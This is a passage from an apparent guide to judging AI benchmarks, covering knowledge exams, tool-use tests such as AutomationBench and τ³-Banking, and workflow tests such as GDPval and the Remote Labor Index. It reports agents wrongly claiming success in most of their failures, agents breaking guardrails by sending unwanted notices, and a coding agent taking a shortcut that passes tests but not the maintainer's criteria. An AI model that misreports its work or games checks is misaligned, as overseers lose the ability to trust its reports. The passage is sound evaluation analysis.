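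The hallucination rate in the last row is the share of incorrect answers among all replies that were not correct. This rate can be misleading on its own. A model with 95 correct answers and 5 wrong ones has a rate of 100%, while one that gets 20 right, 8 wrong and declines 72 has a rate of 10%. The Artificial Analysis index therefore weights accuracy at 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. In the table's example, guessing would contribute 7 points to the index and declining 11.

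Real models differ in this way. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out to about 59% right and under 5% wrong. In 1,000 questions, Fable would give roughly 90 more correct answers than Carbon and 170 more wrong ones.

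Fable comes out ahead only when a wrong answer does less than about 0.54 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may be true for a researcher who checks every claim anyway, but not for a clerk who copies answers into client letters. The net score treats the harm of a wrong answer as equal to the good of a correct one, which is still too lenient for most jobs like the clerk's.

Answering cautiously is not enough for a high net score either. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not in the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%.

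### Reasoning over long documents

GDP.pdf supplies the knowledge needed to answer each question. Its 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages of professional documents, an average of about 46 pages per task, and the model has to find and combine the relevant information. Artificial Analysis gives the model the full extracted text, plus page images if the model accepts them, and the model answers in one turn without tools. Artificial Analysis runs each task five times.

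All-or-nothing scoring makes models look worse than a reader might expect. If a model met each of a task's thirteen or so criteria 92% of the time, independently, it would meet them all in about 34% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 31% to 33% in September are therefore compatible with meeting more than nine in ten criteria on average. Failures usually cluster in the harder tasks, though, in which case the share of criteria met would be lower. Artificial Analysis also publishes the average share of criteria met. A lawyer who must not miss a clause needs the all-or-nothing score, but an analyst who wants a draft to correct can use the average.

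The judge for GDP.pdf grades answers without the source document. It can detect that a required figure is missing, but it cannot detect an invented figure that no criterion mentions, so a good score does not rule out fabrication elsewhere in the answer.

Surge AI, which created the test, sends the original PDF through each provider's own document feature and uses a different judge. Artificial Analysis warns that its results and Surge's are not directly comparable, even though the tasks are the same.

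| Exam | What it mainly isolates | How graders check the answer | High score reported in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Specialist knowledge and reasoning, in separate halves | LLM judge compares it with the known answer | 68% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | Saturated |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | Program | 98% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics, with code | Grading server | GPT-6 Astra led in October |
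| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual recall and knowing when to decline | LLM judge, with a penalty for errors | 54 net |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long documents | LLM judge, with a rubric | 31–33% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar rules by acting | Results in the game | 99.9% |

A buyer rarely needs more than three of these tests. HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience both test knowledge, but only AA-Omniscience penalises wrong guesses. GDP.pdf is worth adding for buyers whose work consists of reading contracts or reports.

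### What a single reply leaves out

Exam questions don't test whether a model can recover from the consequences of a mistake, because each question ends when the model replies. A customer-service agent that opens the wrong order has to notice that the items don't match and look again. Exams also don't require a model to follow a plan for two hours or decide whether a set of files is ready for a client. CritPt v2 and ARC-AGI-3 test a little of this, since the model can run code or make a move and see the result, but their problems are self-contained and someone else has defined what counts as solved.

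A model can trail far behind on an expert-knowledge exam and still lead on command-line work. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 31 points below Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, but in the same set of results it came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. A company that screened models by exam alone would have rejected the one with the best command-line result. Scale Labs warns that high accuracy on its exam would not by itself show that a system could do research independently.

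Hard exams also miss lapses on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 simple prompts in families of four close variants. For example, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of individual prompts correctly, but on average they got all four variants right in only 85.8% of families.

Much of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right 89% of the time. The drop still matters in practice, since a real job may contain hundreds of easy steps. But the researchers selected prompts partly because it was surprising that a leading model failed them, so their figures overstate how often models fail on everyday questions. Their scores need the same caution as those from Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers also chose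 questions that models failed.

### Whether to drop a saturated exam

If the leading models all score above 90% on an exam, it is right to remove it when ranking those models. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the difference between 94% and 95% is about two questions. Including it in an index adds noise and slightly rewards models that have seen the answers.

Most models in use are not the leading ones, however. A company that wants to run a small model on its own machines may be choosing between one that scores 45% on GPQA Diamond and one that scores 60%. That gap is about 30 questions, or three standard errors, so the exam separates the two models well, and the human baselines of 34% and 65% help to interpret both scores. On HLE-Diamond, both models might score so low that the results would hardly distinguish them.

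Old exams are also cheap to repeat, and years of published results let evaluators compare a new small model with a well-known one from 2024. If a model known to score 90% suddenly scores 70%, the evaluator has probably broken something, such as the instructions or the program that extracts answers. Asking 198 short questions is an inexpensive way to find out before starting a run that costs thousands of dollars. Artificial Analysis still lists GPQA Diamond among its evaluations but no longer counts it towards the index. Most portfolios would suit a similar arrangement, in which evaluators run the exam and publish the result for weaker models but give it no weight when ranking the best.

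## Choosing tests of tool use

Tool-use tests measure whether a model can act on an answer, while exams only measure whether it knows one. The tasks range from a single function call to a desktop job that takes a person more than an hour. Short tests are cheaper to run and their failures are easier to trace, but long tests are closer to real work.

### From one function call to a whole desktop

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a widely used reference point, started with the simplest case. A model gets a request and a list of functions, and must write the right call or recognise that no function fits. BFCL uses a syntax tree to break the call into its parts and compares them with those of the expected call, because comparing the text letter by letter would reject correct calls that list the arguments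 in a different order. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method tolerates reordered arguments and formatting differences but requires the right data types. If the expected quantity is the number 2, for example, the text "two" fails. The check does not run the call, so it may miss whether the call makes sense for the job, as *MAVEN* (2026) points out.

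The current version, BFCL v4, tests much more than the form of a call. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, lists 5,106 graded items, with 10% of the score for calls to invented functions, 10% for calls to real ones, 10% for recognising irrelevant functions, 30% for conversations of several turns and 40% for longer agent tasks. A model that scores 95% on the first three parts and 50% on the last two gets 63.5% overall. A developer who only needs a small model to write valid calls should use the scores on the first three parts instead of the total.

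The τ-bench family adds a customer and a written policy. In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic-economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook. The software enforces only some of the rules. Yao and colleagues explain that it rejects a payment method missing from the customer's profile but accepts any number of paid bags, so the agent has to work out the baggage allowance from the customer's membership and cabin. A second version, τ²-bench, lets the customer act on the shared records or equipment too, as when a telephone company's support agent talks someone through a repair.

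The third version includes τ³-Banking, which is set in an invented bank with 698 internal documents (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026, *τ-Knowledge*). The agent starts with 14 tools and can use each of another 51 only after finding the document that mentions it. On average, a task requires about 19 documents and 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it.

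Claude Opus 4.5 solved 24.7% of the banking tasks when it had to search for the documents, and 39.7% when the researchers gave it exactly the documents each task needed. Poor search therefore explains only some of the failures. In others, the agent had the rules and misapplied them. For example, the bank refuses to raise a credit limit while a dispute is pending, and many agents failed because they handled the dispute and the credit limit increase in the order the customer requested them.

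Other tests give the agent a large set of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs, called MCP servers, to offer tools to an AI model. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers with 220 tools, and every task includes plausible tools that the agent doesn't need. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks across 32 applications, with deliberately vague requests and about 27 turns per task. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 38.6% in October 2025. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 512 tools and 164 database tables, and has 1,150 tasks in areas such as personnel and IT support. Thirty of those tasks are impossible because a tool is missing or a policy forbids the request, and the agent should decline them without changing anything. The best model did so 53.9% of the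 time.

AutomationBench omits MCP and has the agent call business software through its APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is the relevant test for the many companies that have software without a usable API. Its agents see screenshots of a real desktop and operate it much as a person would, though they may also write code. The 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the guidelines, find the amounts in receipts and bank records, take account of an email that arrives while it works, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

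OSWorld 2.0 checks about 27 points per task. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 54.8% with partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld. Desktop work is expensive to test. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $34 per task on OSWorld 2.0 at its highest effort, compared with $1.80 on AutomationBench. A high score doesn't prove an agent uses a mouse well, because GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files.

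The software and the people an agent will deal with mostly determine which of these tests to choose.

| What the agent will do | Test to start with | A gap to cover separately |
|---|---|---|
| Write single function calls inside another program | The first three parts of BFCL | Whether the calls achieve anything |
| Talk to customers under a written policy | τ³-Banking | How confused or careless customers behave |
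| Update records in several business applications | AutomationBench | Whether it asks when a request is unclear, since it can't ask anyone there |
| Work in a company with hundreds of internal tools | EnterpriseOps-Gym | The content of the documents it writes |
| Operate software that has no API | OSWorld 2.0 | Cheaper routes, if an API becomes available |

### One AutomationBench task

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one sales task in full. The company has just closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal", and the agent must mark the deal as won and notify the team specified by the company's routing policy. It must also confirm the customer's tier from a spreadsheet, convert currencies if necessary, and check for open support problems.

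The agent has only two tools. The first searches about 500 API descriptions by keyword and returns the five best matches. The second sends a request to whichever API the agent picks. For example, the agent might search for "list opportunities", read how to format that request for the sales system, and send it. If the system returns three similar deals, Meridian Corp at €120,000, Meridian Solutions at $150,000 and Meridian Corporation at $95,000, the agent must choose the first.

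The agent searches further and finds the spreadsheets, which contain outdated rows. An exchange rate of 1.30 dollars per euro from 25 January replaced the 10 January rate of 1.10, so the deal is worth $156,000. The customer's tier was Mid-Market in December but has been Enterprise since 12 January. The routing policy is in an email that the request does not point to. Under this policy, Enterprise deals go to the executive team, and also to the support-escalation team if the customer has an open problem marked Critical or High. This customer has one, but it is filed under the parent company. The agent then updates the deal and sends two emails.

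When the agent stops, a program checks six conditions in the simulated applications:

1. The right deal is marked as won.
2. The executive team has an email with the deal's name, $156,000 and the word Enterprise.
3. The support-escalation team has an email with the same details.
4. The head of sales has received no notice.
5. The small-business team has received no notice.
6. The general sales address has received no notice.

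Agents often report that they have finished a job when they have not. Shepard and Salimans (2026) found in *AutomationBench* that Opus 4.7 wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%.

Most of the difficulty in tool-use tests lies in working out what to do. When Shepard and Salimans added hints about which APIs to call, without giving the values to fill in, even the small model Claude Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. Without hints, Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5%. In Malay and colleagues' simulated company, a plan written by a person raised scores by 14 to 35 percentage points, while adding irrelevant tools made almost no difference. A long list of tools is therefore a weak reason to prefer one test over another. Tests are harder when their tasks hide the rules and the relevant facts.

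### Objectives, guardrails and partial credit

In the Meridian task, the first three conditions are objectives and the last three are guardrails. Zapier gives a point only if all six hold, while Artificial Analysis, which runs the same private tasks, gives partial credit for objectives unless the agent breaks a guardrail. The table shows how five ways of handling the deal score under both rules and under a third, naive rule that counts the conditions that hold at the end.

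| What the agent does | Objectives met | Guardrails broken | Zapier | Artificial Analysis | Naive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 3 of 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misses the parent company's open problem | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0% | 67% | 83% |
| Uses the old exchange rate in both emails | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Emails the correct notice to all five addresses | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
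| Nothing | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

An intact guardrail shouldn't earn credit, because the guardrails already hold at the start and the naive rule gives an agent half marks for doing nothing. But breaking one has to lower the score, as the fourth row shows. If scoring ignored the guardrails, an agent could meet every objective by emailing everyone, and training on that score would reward it for doing so. Giving the whole task a zero treats a harmless extra notice like a serious leak, and a smaller penalty is possible. But a company can't unsend an email, and if the score could hide damage, the company would have to check every finished task for it.

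An agent that did nothing also gets the same zero as one that completed the whole task but sent an extra email. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes the number of violations separately. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports rates at launch in July from 0.46 violations per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. The count is not useful on its own, since the lowest rates now belong to small, weak models such as Gemma 3 12B (0.00), most likely because they change very little.

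GPT-6 Astra's result in September 2026 shows how much the scoring rule matters. Astra scored 68.5% under Artificial Analysis's rule, but completed only 41.6% of the workflows (about 273 of 657) with every objective met and no guardrail broken. The other 26.9 points of its score came from the remaining 384 or so tasks, on which it averaged 46%, including the zeros for broken guardrails.

Partial credit is useful for comparing models because it separates an agent that nearly finishes from one that hardly starts. But a manager who reads 68.5% as the share of workflows the agent can take over would be wrong about roughly one in four. Someone would have to find out what was missing from the 58% it left unfinished, probably without help from the agent's own report. The same caution applies to Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which OpenAI reported as a partial score on the subset of tasks that work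 offline. OpenAI gave no completion rate, and the earlier result for Opus 4.8 suggests it could be much lower.

### Succeeding every time

A single score also doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%.

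Suppose another agent always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%. Its pass@1 is also 90%, but its pass^8 is still 90%. The second agent is much easier to deploy, because a company can identify the requests it fails and send those to a person. Exam scores don't show this difference, because evaluators usually ask each question once and mostly report the average when they repeat an exam.

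Evaluators estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, which is too high on average because six out of eight may have been a lucky result.

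Real agents fall between the two extremes. GPT-4o, which solved about 61% of the τ-bench shop tasks per attempt, had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and very poor on others. *E-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents change the settings of real products and get no partial credit, shows the split more directly. The model Kimi K3 solved 58.8% of the tasks on all three attempts, 28.8% on only some attempts and 12.4% on none, a split that its average of 73.8% doesn't show.

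The 87.6% is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. This measure suits a safety team that wants to know whether an attacker could get a harmful result from a model, since an attacker can keep trying. It is less suitable for customer service, because a customer whose refund goes wrong doesn't get seven more attempts.

Most tool-use tests report neither figure. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for reporting a single run under ideal conditions, and notes that even τ-bench leaves out disturbances such as tools that fail. AutomationBench also runs each task once. Shepard and Salimans say that its total usually varies by less than 1% between runs, but this is weak evidence that an agent solves the same tasks each time. A model with a 10% chance on each of 600 tasks would solve a different set every time, yet its total would typically move by only about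 1.2 points.

### Where the simulations fall short

The language model that plays the customer in the τ-bench family makes mistakes. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service experience check 194 conversations from τ³-Banking. In four of them, the simulated customer did something that could make the task impossible, such as inventing a detail needed to verify its identity. If that happens at random in 2% of conversations, even a perfect agent would reach a pass^4 of only about 92%. This will matter more once the best agents, which now solve a quarter of the tasks, solve nearly all of them.

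In other ways, simulated customers are too easy to serve. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike real people, theirs do not vary in expertise, use local expressions or write unclear sentences. A company that serves the public should expect its agent to do worse with real customers than on the benchmark.

Written policies make scoring difficult because each task must have exactly one correct result. If a task doesn't specify how the customer wants to pay, two good conversations may end with different records, and the program will mark one of them wrong. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and rechecked those that agents rarely solved. Fixing the gaps made the scores fairer, but it also removed the cases in which a real employee has to use judgment because the policy doesn't cover the situation. Such checks also miss some mistakes in the tasks and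 graders. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a corrected version of τ³-Banking because the earlier grader had misjudged some conversations in which the agent ran into a problem and recovered.

The simulated software is also cleaner than real software. AutomationBench copies the structure of real APIs, including common errors, but the agent never has to log in. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) collected 527 MCP tools by leaving out servers that require a key, which excludes many services a company would pay for. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that such environments tend to lack conflicting timestamps, incomplete records, and lists that stop after a certain number of entries without any sign that there are more. Given such data, models that had done well on simpler tests issued wrong refunds or exposed customers' personal details. A buyer can check for this cheaply by running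 the agent on an uncorrected copy of the company's own records.

Tool-use tests also become outdated quickly. The best model scored 9.9% on AutomationBench in April 2026. By December, the leading models finished 68% of the marketing workflows and 65% of the finance workflows, though finance had been the hardest area in July. In Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, the top models meet about 94% of objectives if guardrail violations are ignored, yet the best score is 79.3%. Most of the lost points therefore come from agents doing things they shouldn't have done, so the test is still useful but now mainly measures restraint.

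The top score on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 51% in July, and Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* listed it at 51.1% in December. The tasks may be harder, or faulty checks may be failing correct work. Some faults are likely among more than a thousand sets of hand-written checks. An evaluator should read a sample of the failures that several strong models share before treating such a plateau as a limit on what agents can do.

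### The four documents in the audit folder

One EnterpriseOps-Gym task asks the agent to prepare for an external audit. The agent must create a shared folder with four documents: financial records showing revenue of $47.2 million by quarter, a log of user logins, a checklist and instructions for the auditors. It must also give two auditors temporary access, mark two technical incidents as resolved and delete an old budget report. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) describes five database queries that grade the task by checking that both incidents are resolved, that the folder exists and holds exactly four files, and that the auditors have permission to view it.

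None of these checks, as described, covers the contents of the documents. An agent could pass by filling the folder with four files of nonsense, while one that wrote four excellent documents and added a fifth file would score zero. AutomationBench checks the text of messages, but only for particular strings, such as a deal's name and amount, so a rude or confusing email that contains them passes. OSWorld 2.0 uses a language model to judge things like an edited image or the tone of an email, but those judgments make up only 11.5% of the total score.

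Checks on records are reliable because they avoid questions of quality. That is enough for many jobs, such as issuing a refund, which is either correct or not. For the audit folder, a high score shows that the agent can put the right number of files in the right place and give the right people access. An auditor would still have to read the files to judge their quality.

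## Choosing tests of whole pieces of work

Graders in a workflow test read the files, as the auditor would have to. Their verdicts depend heavily on which work the test's makers chose. In October 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% against professionals on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI).

### Four choices behind a workflow test

Test makers need work that somebody has already done. Mazeika and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork, a marketplace for remote work, and paid them $41 on average for the brief, input files and finished product of an earlier job. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals write tasks based on their own work, which brings in occupations that companies rarely outsource. Programming tests usually start from changes that developers made to public code. Each source has a weakness. Freelancers can sell only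 work they are allowed to share, professionals may tidy up a messy job when they write it down, and an agent may find the original code change online.

Test makers also decide how much context to give the agent. GDPval's prompts include directions to the right data and details of the expected format, and expert graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length by removing such directions, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

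Working time is easy to compare, though the figures are people's own estimates. Half of GDPval's public tasks take a professional five hours or less. The median RLI project took 11.5 hours, and the mean is 28.9 hours because a few projects took more than 100.

The test's makers then have to define success, using automatic tests, a checklist, or a person who decides whether a client would accept the work. Only the person can catch faults that nobody foresaw, but their time is expensive.

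### GDPval and its 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer, meaning that at least 60% of the tasks, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

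The researchers accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied to write tasks, and those they accepted had 14 years of experience on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product that the professional made in response. A lead industrial engineer described redesign tasks with precise measurements, where the layout had to keep things visible and reduce walking.

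For the 220 public tasks, graders from the same occupation see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, which they rank. The graders can sometimes guess which product came from an AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader who recognises a model may rank its work higher or lower as a result.

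The graders' written reasons describe faults that exams and tool-use tests rarely detect. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions fully, and Gemini and Grok often promised a file without delivering it. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Longer instructions that told it to check its own files removed the squares but only reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors to 64%.

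Other experts then rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. They judged about 3% of it catastrophic (for example, a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer) and another 26% unusable. About 48% was usable but weaker than the professional's. They preferred GPT-5's version for the remaining 23%, which shows how often experts disagree.

An employer also has to pay for checking. On average, a professional takes 404 minutes to do a public task and 109 minutes to review a product. Suppose an employee tries GPT-5 once, keeps the result if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole job by hand. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and has a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. For GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the same calculation gives 464 minutes, which is slower than working unaided.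 Under these assumptions, a model starts to save time at a win rate of about 28%. The calculation ignores catastrophic mistakes, which in some jobs could wipe out the savings from hundreds of successes.

Artificial Analysis runs the same 220 tasks under the name GDPval-AA. LLM judges compare one model's product with another's, and the company fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at an Elo rating of 1,600. The comparisons include no professional's work, so a rating shows how a model compares with DeepSeek but not whether it would beat a professional such as an accountant. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its index in version 5.

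### The Remote Labor Index and its 240 projects

Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out categories whose work evaluators could not judge from finished files, such as local photography, search-engine optimisation (where the results take time to appear) and back-end programming. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers, rejected unsuitable or incomplete ones, and added some from elsewhere. The final 240 cover 23 of Upwork's categories.

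Evaluators judge whether each of the agent's products falls short of what a reasonable client would accept, satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work did, or exceeds that work in quality. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive either of the two better verdicts. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement, which is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Agreement will be stronger evidence now that the best agents pass a large share of projects.

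| Reported | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5, or 35 of 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only those 218 when the US government restricted access to the model. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, or 38 of 240, so Fable 5 must have succeeded on three of the 22 projects judged later.

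The November figures come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the 10 November leaderboard. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects over Opus 5.5 is far too large to be due to chance. The systems in second to fifth place are within ten projects of one another, so a different set of 240 jobs could easily reorder them.

According to the Dutch report, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the best score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and cheaper than people. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings, which fits the first claim. But progress was uneven. Fable 5.1 completed only five more projects than Fable 5, and then Fable 5.2 more than doubled the total. Some of the rise also came from better setups, since by July the agents had more than 30 professional applications, much larger budgets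 and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The score also can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%.

The automation rate counts a cheap logo the same as an expensive 3D model. Half of the 240 projects cost $200 or less, while the full set cost about $144,000. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but would have done at most $24,000 worth of work, or 17% of the total. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much each agent would have earned, which is the better figure for an economist.

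### Why the two tests disagree

Length does not seem to be the main reason GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and only 1.7% on the RLI. The RLI's freelance projects are longer, and on GDPval models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI did not fall as the human working time rose. That finding is based on models from 2026, because earlier ones completed too few projects to show a pattern. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a skilled musician but still beyond the models, while digital art that takes a person hours may take a model minutes.

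The different definitions of success don't explain the gap either. GDPval counts a usable report as a loss if the professional's is slightly better, while the RLI can pass work of somewhat lower quality if it meets the brief as well as the professional's does and a client would accept it. Experts judged about 71% of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval to be usable or better than the professional's. Counting all usable work as a success would raise GPT-5's score from 39% to roughly 80% and widen the gap between the tests. GDPval is more lenient in one respect, because a poor product can win if the professional's is worse, but this rarely happens because reviewers checked the professionals' work repeatedly.

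Differences in file type explain more. A typical GDPval task ends in a single file, usually a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Many freelance projects end in 3D models, technical drawings, video or audio, and the parts have to match, so a render of a bathroom has to show the same room as the floor plan. According to the Dutch report, Scale AI still finds agents weakest on projects of this kind, such as a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side.

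The file types depend on how the researchers selected the work. GDPval covers the best-paid office occupations and leaves out jobs that need proprietary software, private data, conversations or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval mostly measures tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Their own collection, the RLI, contains more design and media work and excludes back-end programming, which AI models would probably do well. The agents' best categories on the RLI include writing reports and finding and organising data, which resemble GDPval's office work.

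Nobody has had the same graders judge both sets of tasks, so we don't know how much each cause contributes. A buyer can still use the difference. An insurer that produces reports should give more weight to GDPval, and an architecture firm should look at the RLI.

### Projects with thousands of files

AA-Briefcase requires the agent to find its own context. Its 91 tasks belong to four business scenarios, each lasting several weeks with two to five tasks a week. The agent gets a folder of materials such as exported Slack chats, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers, some real and some invented. A scenario can have thousands of files. The agent has no internet access and cannot ask questions, so it has to state its assumptions when it submits the work.

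The weeks are less connected than they sound, because the agent starts each task without its own earlier work, and later tasks may supply every model with the same standard versions of the earlier documents. A bad forecast in week one therefore can't spoil week three, which makes the scores easier to interpret. But the test can't show whether an agent would notice and fix its own earlier mistake, which is a large part of managing a real project.

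Artificial Analysis combines rubric scores and judges' comparisons of the analysis and the presentation into one Elo rating. The test has only four scenarios, so a model that knows one industry well has an advantage on about a quarter of it.

### Jobs at the command line

The 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 cover software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. An agent passes a task only if its result passes every automatic test. In one task, the agent has to rewrite the part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that decides whether two networks have the same structure. The new version must give the same answers and run at least 5,000 times faster.

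The written task is extremely precise, listing the features that the agent can ignore and describing the hidden tests. A strong score on Terminal-Bench therefore shows that an agent can solve hard technical problems once someone has defined them. It gives much less evidence about how the agent would handle a two-line request from a colleague.

Terminal-Bench-Science applies the same format to research. Scientists contributed and reviewed tasks drawn from their own practice. Version 0.1 has 70 tasks: 19 in the life sciences, 17 each in the physical and mathematical sciences, 9 in engineering and 8 in the earth sciences. Each earth science task is worth 12.5 percentage points of that subject's score, so a laboratory should look at the total or read the individual tasks.

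### Would the maintainer merge it?

A project may still reject code that passes every automatic test. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite experiments by METR in which models with high scores on programming tests often wrote changes that human maintainers would not accept. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into a project. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, had maintainers of open-source projects write FrontierCode's tasks and define what they would merge.

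In one task, the agent has to add a warning-printing function to a C++ program and use it for every warning in the code. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The text on the screen is identical, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go to the file. The maintainer had ruled out this shortcut in advance, so the attempt scored zero.

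Each task has blocking criteria, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it, and other criteria for matters such as style. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. Graders also run the agent's tests on the old, faulty code, where they must fail, since a test that passes on both versions has not detected the fault. Another check is that the agent changed only what it needed to.

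Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the October edition, which has more projects, larger changes and prompts that leave more for the agent to infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on the previous edition and by 27.8 on this one, so the harder tasks separate these two models much better.

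Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% may understate its share of mergeable changes, because a change that meets all the blocking criteria can still lose marks for style. It must have met those criteria in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply in everyday work. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because reviewers found subtle faults in the originals. Cognition gives no score for human programmers, so we don't know how many ordinary contributors would pass.

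### Agents' Last Exam

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to cover far more professions without paying human graders. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and the researchers keep about 90% of the tasks private. Most tasks require both a command line and ordinary desktop programs.

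Programs do most of the grading. In many tasks, the product must pass a basic check before it earns a score for quality. For instance, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the finished surface matches the design. The researchers rejected proposals that could be graded only by general judgement. They would not accept "design an RPG game with monsters", but would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. The test therefore covers many professions but little of the open-ended work within them.

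The public tasks come in three tiers, and the results date from June 2026. The columns show the share of tasks each agent completed in full.

| Agent | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | Last-Exam (38 tasks) | Overall | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
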